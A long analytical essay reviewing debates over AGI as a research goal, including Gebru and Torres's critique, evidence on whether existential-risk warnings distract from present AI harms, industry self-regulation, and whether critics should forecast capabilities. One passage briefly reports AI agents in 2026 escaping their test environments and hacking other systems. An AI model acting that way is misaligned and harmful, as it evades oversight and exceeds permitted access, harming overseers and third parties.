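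"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" describes six traps. Talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus, because people use the same term for different aims. It makes bad science worse, since nobody can refute a claim about something undefined. It presents a choice of values as a technical matter. In the "goal lottery", incentives or luck determine the goal, and the paper's example is OpenAI's choice of economic value as the measure. "Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for, which, like documentation debt, becomes harder to fix later. The sixth trap is excluding other disciplines and communities from setting the goals.

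The definitions Gebru and Torres collected illustrate the first trap. One, from Goertzel and his co-editor, requires a program to have its own "worries" and "feelings". A system could do most of the world's paid work and still not meet that definition. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told President Trump that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, as Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI really be the goal of artificial intelligence research?* reports. Unless Son says which definition he meant, it could be impossible to tell whether he was right when the term ends.

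Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to replace the vague goal of AGI with many specific goals, try more than one approach to each, and include more kinds of people in choosing them. They don't ask researchers to give up ambition. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, though it makes clear whom the work is for.

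A reasonable objection is that the pursuit of general systems has worked. Large general models now do well in mathematics, programming and medicine, and a field that had insisted on specific goals might not have built them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention that researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind these models, for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided. They rightly take this as a warning against letting fashion narrow research, but it is also a reason not to be too sure which goals are unproductive. In their favour, the successes that persuade people tend to be specific. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely long before anyone spoke of AGI, and nobody had to decide whether Claude was "general" to check its proof.

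### Impossible, distant or undesirable

Critics of AGI often move between saying that nobody can build it, that nobody will build it soon and that nobody should. Some of their arguments depend more than others on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

| Argument | What it assumes about AGI | If systems become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| The pursuit continues aims from eugenics | That people are trying to build it | The aims are no better or worse, but more people may get what they aim for |
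| Nobody can test a system without bounds | That people are trying to build it | The danger grows, and so may the cost of doing without |
| It is a bad goal for research | That researchers have not agreed what it is | Little changes until they agree |
| It would end in extinction (Torres) | That it is possible | The warning becomes more urgent |
| It is a "magical machine god" (Gebru) | That it does not exist, and perhaps cannot | The claim becomes harder to defend |

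Progress in AI strengthens the engineering argument more than the others. A weak system that does something its tests didn't cover usually produces nonsense, as Galactica did, but a strong one may competently do something nobody wanted, like the agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 and hacked other systems. More capable agents also have more possible courses of action. One that chooses among 20 actions at each of 10 steps has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, paths through a task. Testers can sample these paths, but they can easily miss a rare disastrous one. However, if progress also lets general systems do valuable work that no bounded tool can do, refusing to build them means giving up more, and that part of the argument gets weaker.

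Gebru and Torres wrote the paper together but don't seem to expect the same future. Torres told Religion News Service that even if the race to build AGI goes as well as it can, it will leave humanity "disempowered and eliminated". That forecast assumes the technology works, and it is close to Yudkowsky's, although Torres counts him as part of the movement they oppose. Gebru speaks as if there were nothing to forecast. In her November 2026 interview with Duran, she compared the belief in machine gods to a zombie infection and called the present moment perhaps the craziest "AI summer", or period of high investment, in history. She has seen earlier rounds of the same talk and thinks the main difference now is "more money".

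Gebru may mean that no godlike system exists today, which is a description of the present, or that nobody will ever build one, which is a forecast she has to defend like any other. Her engineering argument doesn't need either claim. If she combines it with them, a listener who comes to believe that AGI is close may decide that she was wrong about its safety as well, even though a system that nobody can test would be more dangerous if it were close.

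## Whether warnings about future AI distract from present harm or serve the companies

Gebru objects to predictions of superintelligence partly because of their effect on people. She and other critics say these warnings draw attention away from present harms, advertise AI companies' products and help those companies avoid regulation. These claims concern how people and companies behave today, so researchers can look for evidence without knowing what AI will be able to do in ten years.

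### The distraction claim

In a 2022 *Wired* article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru argued that effective altruism had influenced AI research for the worse and created a race to develop harmful systems. This is a stronger charge than distraction, because it implies that money meant to make AI safe helped fund its development. The movement's early funding of OpenAI and Anthropic gives her argument some support.

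In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors criticized the letter.

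Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that they agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought fantasies of utopia or apocalypse were a dangerous distraction. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. A legislature could pass all of these without taking a view on the letter's "powerful digital minds".

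Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether such warnings distract the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated various harms. The table shows how the existential headlines changed their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation:

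| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, their concern should have fallen, but only one of the changes is negative. That decrease narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger repeat. The only change that stayed significant was the +0.18, a slight increase in concern. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

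The study's title goes further than its results. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which overstates the finding. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but an editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with a week of hearings has to choose, and critics are mostly complaining about those choices. Joy Buolamwini's version of the claim, for example, is about "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The study's participants also read only five headlines, which is very different from years of coverage.

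Warnings of extinction may not hold people's interest well enough to distract them from present harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this argument.

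### Money, searches and legislation

Evidence about institutions is scarcer, and most of it comes from Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023). Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety researchers than to their critics, but he also publishes the figures that weaken his case.

One set of figures covers grants from two large foundations that support AI ethics. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The annual amount therefore rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 just after warnings of extinction had been in the news. Ford's annual support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League roughly quadrupled. The MacArthur Foundation also gave Gebru's institute $1 million in 2021, and Grunewald lists no renewal. These figures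 make a collapse in funding implausible, but we can't tell from them whether the institute would have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Grunewald also looked at Google searches. He estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 and reduced searches about copyright by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He admits that his model leaves out other things that could have affected the searches.

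President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though warnings about extinction had been in the news for months. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. They may be right, but a summit has limited time, and the agenda is Grunewald's best example of one topic crowding out another.

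In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out as a formal argument the claim that talk about existential risk distracts from present harms. They list four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk causes it and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think it more likely that the release of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk than that the worry caused the investment.

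Uuk and co-authors conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. Their paper isn't independent confirmation, because Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, and much of the evidence comes from Grunewald. They also admit that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this would achieve nothing.

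Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also made the distraction claim in November 2023, when he warned against letting "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out more immediate problems. If a claim is suspect because it suits an AI company, then Clegg's claim is suspect for the same reason.

### Criti-hype and the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for the work of critics who accept a seller's claims and add alarm, and so help tell the public that the product works. Raji and colleagues later used the term about Cambridge Analytica's critics. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to fears of AI that launches nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips.

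Vinsel himself was criticising academic critics. In a 2024 essay, which Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complained that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped product before many people use it or it has hurt anyone. The complaint would have been fair against chatbot research in 2021, but it matters less now that people use chatbots every day.

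Gebru directs the accusation at those who sell AI. She told Duran that warnings from AI billionaires carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the latest warnings to defence contracts and to share sales planned by OpenAI and Anthropic. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly calls such warnings "politics masked as predictions". The companies do have an incentive to give these warnings, because telling investors that a product could overpower humanity also tells them that it is powerful. Two weeks after Gebru's interview appeared, Anthropic went public in the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

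But Gebru added that the companies were using the same talk "as an excuse not to IPO". If a warning is advertising when a company sells shares and an excuse when it doesn't, then nothing the company does could count as evidence against her claim. Exaggerating the danger would also be an unusual strategy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies played their dangers down, and that an AI company that exaggerates risks inviting regulation. Neither side offers any measurements of whether the warnings attract enough investment to make up for that risk.

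A better way to tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch is to look at what the person gave up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) links to a report that an Anthropic researcher quit that September with a warning about AI that improves itself. People who give up a job to warn the public are unlikely to be trying to raise the company's share price.

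Companies can make sacrifices too, though it is harder to judge how large they are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, so the delay is only weak evidence of sincerity.

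The remedy a warning proposes can also suggest its motive. Someone giving a sincere warning should be willing to accept limits on their own work, whereas a sales pitch tends to end with a reason to trust the seller. The 2023 letter asked every developer to stop, which does not look much like advertising, but a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given OpenAI's competitors time to catch up. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, and Musk founded the rival company xAI. But he had told Gebru of his fears in 2015, long before xAI existed, so he may have been sincere even if he also stood to gain.

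### Self-policing and existing law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the signatories. Each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned an oversight board of about ten people. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying the companies would be "policing each other".

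Two days later Gebru told Democracy Now! that this was "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry had gained control of the rules that should restrain it. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes her saying that technology leaders lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

The accord fits the first half of that charge well. The companies choose their own controls, and a company that breaks its promise faces no consequences, although the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that investors and founders were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

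It is less clear that warnings of catastrophe produced this result. Earlier that month, Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reported that technology executives were calling for regulation and that campaigners did not trust them to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shared that distrust but also called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed. If Trump already believed this, the alternative to the accord without the warnings might have been no accord, rather than a strict law.

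California offers a clearer test because companies there had to take sides on actual bills. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction the year before. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them and told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly for fear of burdening the state's AI companies, but signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and Newsom signed it.

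OpenAI's conduct supports Gebru's charge that AI companies seek self-regulation, since the company fought a law that would have acted on its own chief executive's warning. Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the charge. A critic could reply that large companies sometimes welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, which is also a form of capture. But companies with that motive would lobby for binding rules, while Gebru accuses them of lobbying against such rules. If both count as proof of capture, a company's lobbying can't be evidence against the charge.

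The European Union's AI Act shows that one law can cover both kinds of risk. It bans some present uses, such as building face recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, which is close to what Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The notes to Tech Won't Save Us' *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, a podcast interview with Gebru, cite Billy Perrigo's reporting that OpenAI lobbied to weaken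 the act.

The US government has been harder on the companies than one would expect of a captured regulator. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies equally.

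The industry has not escaped existing law either. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI under ordinary consumer protection law. The agency confirmed this in mid-October, about two weeks after the accord, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The accord could not have prevented these demands, because a voluntary promise doesn't change anyone's legal duties.

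Copyright law gives Gebru more support. Butterick counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work in generative AI, and is a lawyer for plaintiffs in eight of them. In September the federal government intervened in one of the 142, a suit against OpenAI, to argue that training on such work is legal. If the courts agree, the companies will have escaped liability with the government's help, without appealing to superintelligence.

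### Self-serving warnings can be true

Suppose all three accusations were correct. AI could still be as dangerous as the companies say, because the danger depends on what the systems can do and how well people control them. A speaker's motive affects only how much we learn from the fact that they gave a warning. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not)

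Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. An independent scientist would give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so hearing that warning triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. An executive with a selfish motive would give the same warning 60% of the time in either case, so hearing it leaves the probability at 10%. In this invented example, the motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely.

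A legislator who distrusts the companies therefore has good reason to call witnesses who own no shares in them, and to write an audit requirement into law instead of accepting a promise. Some laws would also help with both present and future harm. A company that has to pay for the damage its AI agents cause has a reason to keep them under control, both now and when they are more capable. Swoboda and colleagues similarly suggest that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk.

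Calling these warnings a distraction, though, assumes a forecast of AI's risks. Researchers can measure whether one subject takes attention from another without knowing which deserves it more, but whether the attention went to the wrong place depends on how large the future risk is. Grunewald came to think the argument over distraction was unimportant because people who agreed about the risks would have nothing left to argue about. *Nature* took a side on the forecast in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that called for "serious discussion about actual risks" in place of stories about extinction.

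Critics who think the future risk is negligible have to argue for that directly. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) does so by examining each step in the usual case for catastrophe, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and has goals that are fatal to people. His argument doesn't depend on whether the executives who warn about AI are sincere.

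## Whether critics should take part in forecasting AI capability

Unlike El Louadi, Gebru usually declines to discuss forecasts of catastrophe at all, and some people who share her concerns think this is a mistake. The disagreement is confusing partly because "engaging" with forecasts can mean several things. A critic can test a claim about an existing product, as Gebru and Buolamwini did with face-analysis software. A critic can also forecast how likely some result is by a given date, or work with people who expect a different future, perhaps on a law or a research paper.

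Critics can test AI systems and support policies without making or accepting forecasts of capability. *Gender Shades* made no predictions about face recognition. Gebru and her co-authors rejected the 2023 letter's reference to "powerful digital minds" but agreed with its recommendation on watermarks. Almost everyone in the debate supports testing, but they disagree about whether to refuse forecasts, contest them with evidence, take them seriously, or set them aside and look for policies that people with different forecasts can support.

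### Refusing to forecast

Gebru won't debate whether machine gods exist, because she puts the burden of proof on those who say they do. Bender similarly declined in 2026 to rank models on any scale of progress, since calling one model further along than another would concede that they are progressing toward some goal.

Refusing to engage with forecasts has advantages, because rebutting one takes time and lets the forecaster choose the subject. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm a year since the 2023 letter. The wave of September 2026 followed a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That month President Trump also told the UN General Assembly that people should call the technology "super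 intelligence". Sinha argues that such terms misdirect public concern, and a critic who debates when superintelligence will arrive has already accepted the term.

But a burden of proof only settles what people should believe when nobody has proved anything. They also need a default rule for what to do. In a criminal trial, the defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to prove its case. With new medicines, a company can't sell the product until it has proved that it is safe and effective. Gebru wants the rule for medicines to apply to AI. Her refusal to forecast would work well under that rule, because a regulator could keep an unproven product off the market without estimating anything. But no general law in the United States requires such proof, so a company that fails to show its model is safe can usually release it anyway.

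People who expect rapid progress also claim the benefit of the doubt. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the burden of proof has moved to those who say AI cannot do a given job, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. That is a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI could learn the job, but training on recordings of surgeons, for example, doesn't guarantee that a machine will be able to perform surgery.

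A legislator often has to decide before either side has proved its case. Suppose a precaution would prevent a harm 100 times as bad as the precaution itself. It is worth taking if the chance of the harm is above 1%. Knowing that the danger is unproven doesn't help much, because an unproven danger can still have a 5% chance of being real.

The best argument for critics refusing to forecast is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates of its probability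 often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They add that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Choosing a policy that is acceptable under every plausible future is good advice when such a policy exists. When every option is bad under some plausible future, a legislature still has to choose, even if it refuses to estimate how likely each future is, and its choice will suit some estimates better than others. A critic can leave that choice to someone else, but will then have less say in it.

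### Invention is fast and adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but they do make forecasts. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of products, the decision to use them, and the reorganisation of firms and laws that makes them profitable. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity, because factories didn't gain much from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

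Their evidence on AI is similar. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital program for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the problem yet. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk of crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

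News about models hardly affects this position. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they renamed after the essay, they wrote in September 2025 that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough would be no reason to disagree. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't refute them. But they still make forecasts, now about what hospitals, firms and governments will do rather than what models will do, and those institutions can also surprise people.

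So far the labour market has mostly behaved as Kapoor and Narayanan expected. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), he agreed with them about jobs, since unemployment was below 5% and growth was average, but disagreed about danger. He thought AI's development of abilities that even its makers did not expect could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling a model.

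Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this. Slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to reorganise. But they argue that defenders can use the same tools, and that a ban on selling the best models would help for only a few months, because freely available models are only months behind. They would rather spend money on helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own flaws, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their argument is a forecast about whether attackers or defenders gain more, and they admit that early internet worms badly upset that balance for a while.

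They have also given more prominence to one exception, AI that learns to improve itself. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even then, though they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with self-improving AI as the example. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) then announced a research organisation, STABL, and listed the prospects of self-improvement among the subjects that need evidence. This modest revision is visible only because they had written their expectations down.

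Narayanan and Kapoor face criticism from two sides for calling AI "normal technology". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk that argues for refusing AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor call the label a description, a prediction and a prescription. A teacher may accept the prediction that AI will spread like earlier technologies and still not want it in the classroom.

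### Floors and ceilings

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into those who thought that it "is fake and sucks" and those, including himself, who thought that it was "real and dangerous". He accused the first group of dwelling on AI's limitations while engineers expanded its abilities. His main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had collected questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 answered them correctly. Newton feared that people who expected the whole industry to collapse would not prepare for the harm it could do if it succeeded.

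Some of his evidence was weak. He reported that attempted cyberattacks on Amazon had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, but a count of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded or how many involved AI. He was right about the trend, though, and he had a point that hundreds of millions of users had found value in products that some critics called useless.

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called the two camps a false dichotomy, because a stupid system can also be dangerous. Propagandists can use a model that has no grasp of facts, and an army could let an unreliable one choose targets. He also said that Newton had misreported his view, which was that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but not from simply making language models larger. He thought that even a 5% chance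 that he was wrong about their limits was enough reason for governments to start preparing. In the example of a precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a harm of 100, 5% is well above the 1% threshold. A sceptic who gives a probability can therefore support precautions against something he thinks unlikely.

Later evidence partly supports each of them on the technical point. Marcus insisted that a model could answer his published questions correctly without overcoming the general weakness behind them, and *Humanity's First Exam* has since shown that models can fail close variants of a question they get right. But he also wrote that none of the weaknesses he had named in 2020, including mathematical reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved". That stopped being true of mathematics, at least, in less than two years.

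The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, made much the same distinction as the one between success harm and failure harm. His example was ShotSpotter, a microphone system meant to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported worries about privacy, on the assumption that the system worked. In 2024 the paper covered an audit which found that the system wasted New York officers' time. Newton's camps do not include critics who think a product is dangerous because customers believe the advertising.

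Edward Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, complained that Newton mentioned only vaguely the dangers he claimed to take seriously. Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, counted at least nine kinds of sceptic and found that only one, the neo-Luddites, came close to Newton's description. He put Gebru and Bender in a separate group that regards AI and the companies behind it as powerful. That fits most of Gebru's work on surveillance, but it fits less well with her remarks about "faulty, unreliable systems", which are closer to the view Newton described.

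### Whether critics lose credibility

Others had raised the practical side of Newton's warning before he did. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, posted the argument that calling AI useless loses "everyone whose lived experience of using the tools disproves the critique". Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write working software will not believe a critic who says it produces nonsense, and may then ignore what the critic says about labour or stolen data.

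Being wrong about mathematics doesn't make a critic wrong about wages, so it would be a logical mistake for listeners to discount the critic's views on wages for that reason. They plausibly would anyway, since people can't check everything they hear and have to judge some claims by who makes them. None of the participants in this exchange measured the effect. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* argues that many critics had little credibility to lose, because the industry and the press tend to exclude them until the harm is too obvious to ignore.

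Enthusiasts have made failed forecasts too, and Karpf asks why people forgive them so easily. He expects the public to give Hinton full credit if his prediction about radiologists comes true ten years late. Karpf proposes giving less leeway to people with more power. For example, Elon Musk told governments not to build high-speed rail because his tunnelling company would soon make it obsolete. Karpf thinks Musk was using the forecast to try to block a competing project. Karpf's rule is sensible for deciding whom to scrutinise, but not for judging which forecasts are true. The Musk example is also a reason for critics to take part in forecasting, because a powerful person's forecast can change public spending if nobody contests it.

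A fair comparison would look at whole records. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a critic and an enthusiast each considered the same ten possible breakthroughs for 2026, and only the proof of the Riemann hypothesis happened. The critic gave each a 2% chance, and the enthusiast gave each 60%.

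| | Score on the Riemann proof | Score on each of the nine that failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic (2%) | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.096 |
| Enthusiast (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The critic was badly wrong about the result everyone remembers but still has a much better record overall. A critic who says only that the technology is overhyped has no record to score, so nobody can defend them this way. Critics who refuse to forecast avoid errors that can be counted, but they also can't show that they were mostly right.

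### The argument about the left

The credibility dispute became partisan in early 2026, when Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the American left had persuaded itself to ignore a subject that should concern it. He quoted left-wing magazines that describe chatbots as merely predicting the next word, and traced the idea to Bender and the "stochastic parrot". In his view, Bender knows that she is making a claim about the nature of meaning, which no improvement in the models could refute, but readers who get the idea third-hand think it is a measurement of what the models can do.

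He compares this to an old argument against climate science. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how the gas absorbs heat. "It only predicts the next word" similarly describes a mechanism and lets the listener assume that its effects are small. He also cites a mistaken forecast from the magazine *n+1*, which wrote in the autumn of 2025 that AI's improvement was already slowing and would stall. Readers who believe that would sensibly wait for the crash, and they have little reason to work on regulation or unemployment insurance.

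The comparison with climate is a fair objection to careless uses of the parrot argument. But Kagan-Kans overreaches when he says the left contradicts itself by claiming both that AI can't do people's jobs and that employers will replace them with it. Both can be true, because employers can make that mistake, as Michigan did when it let a faulty program accuse people of fraud. A historian who commented under the essay pointed out another gap. Humanities scholars, the historian wrote, worry less about whether chatbots work than about students getting a calculator before they can add. That worry becomes more serious as the models improve.

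Kagan-Kans acknowledges that left-wing politicians are more alert than the magazines, and names Bernie Sanders. Later that year Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* took this as a sign that AI populism was "having a moment", though not in the way safety advocates had hoped. Left-wing replies to the original essay disagreed. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* rejects the essay's premise, while Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, thinks progressives do risk losing the politics of AI and need "to get our story straight".

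The local votes on data centres in November 2026 are relevant to this dispute. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction across ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

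A voter who thinks AI is a bubble doesn't want to pay for power lines that nobody will need in five years. One who fears superintelligence may hope to slow it down, and one with no opinion on AI may dislike the noise. All three can vote the same way. The results are therefore evidence that critics can win without first getting their forecasts right, although they don't show that any critic persuaded anyone. But a company that loses in one town can build in another, and a limit on construction doesn't change how existing systems affect people. Whether a town was wise to refuse also depends partly on how the industry fares, because that affects how much tax revenue the town gave up.

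### Agreement without a shared forecast

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed forming such alliances deliberately. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it. Judges with opposed philosophies, for example, can reach the same verdict. Stix and Maas thought that people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could agree on AI policy in the same way.

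In *AI safety for everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed published research on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as making a model harder to fool. They argue that tying safety to human extinction puts off researchers who don't believe in that danger, and may turn them against useful safety measures too.

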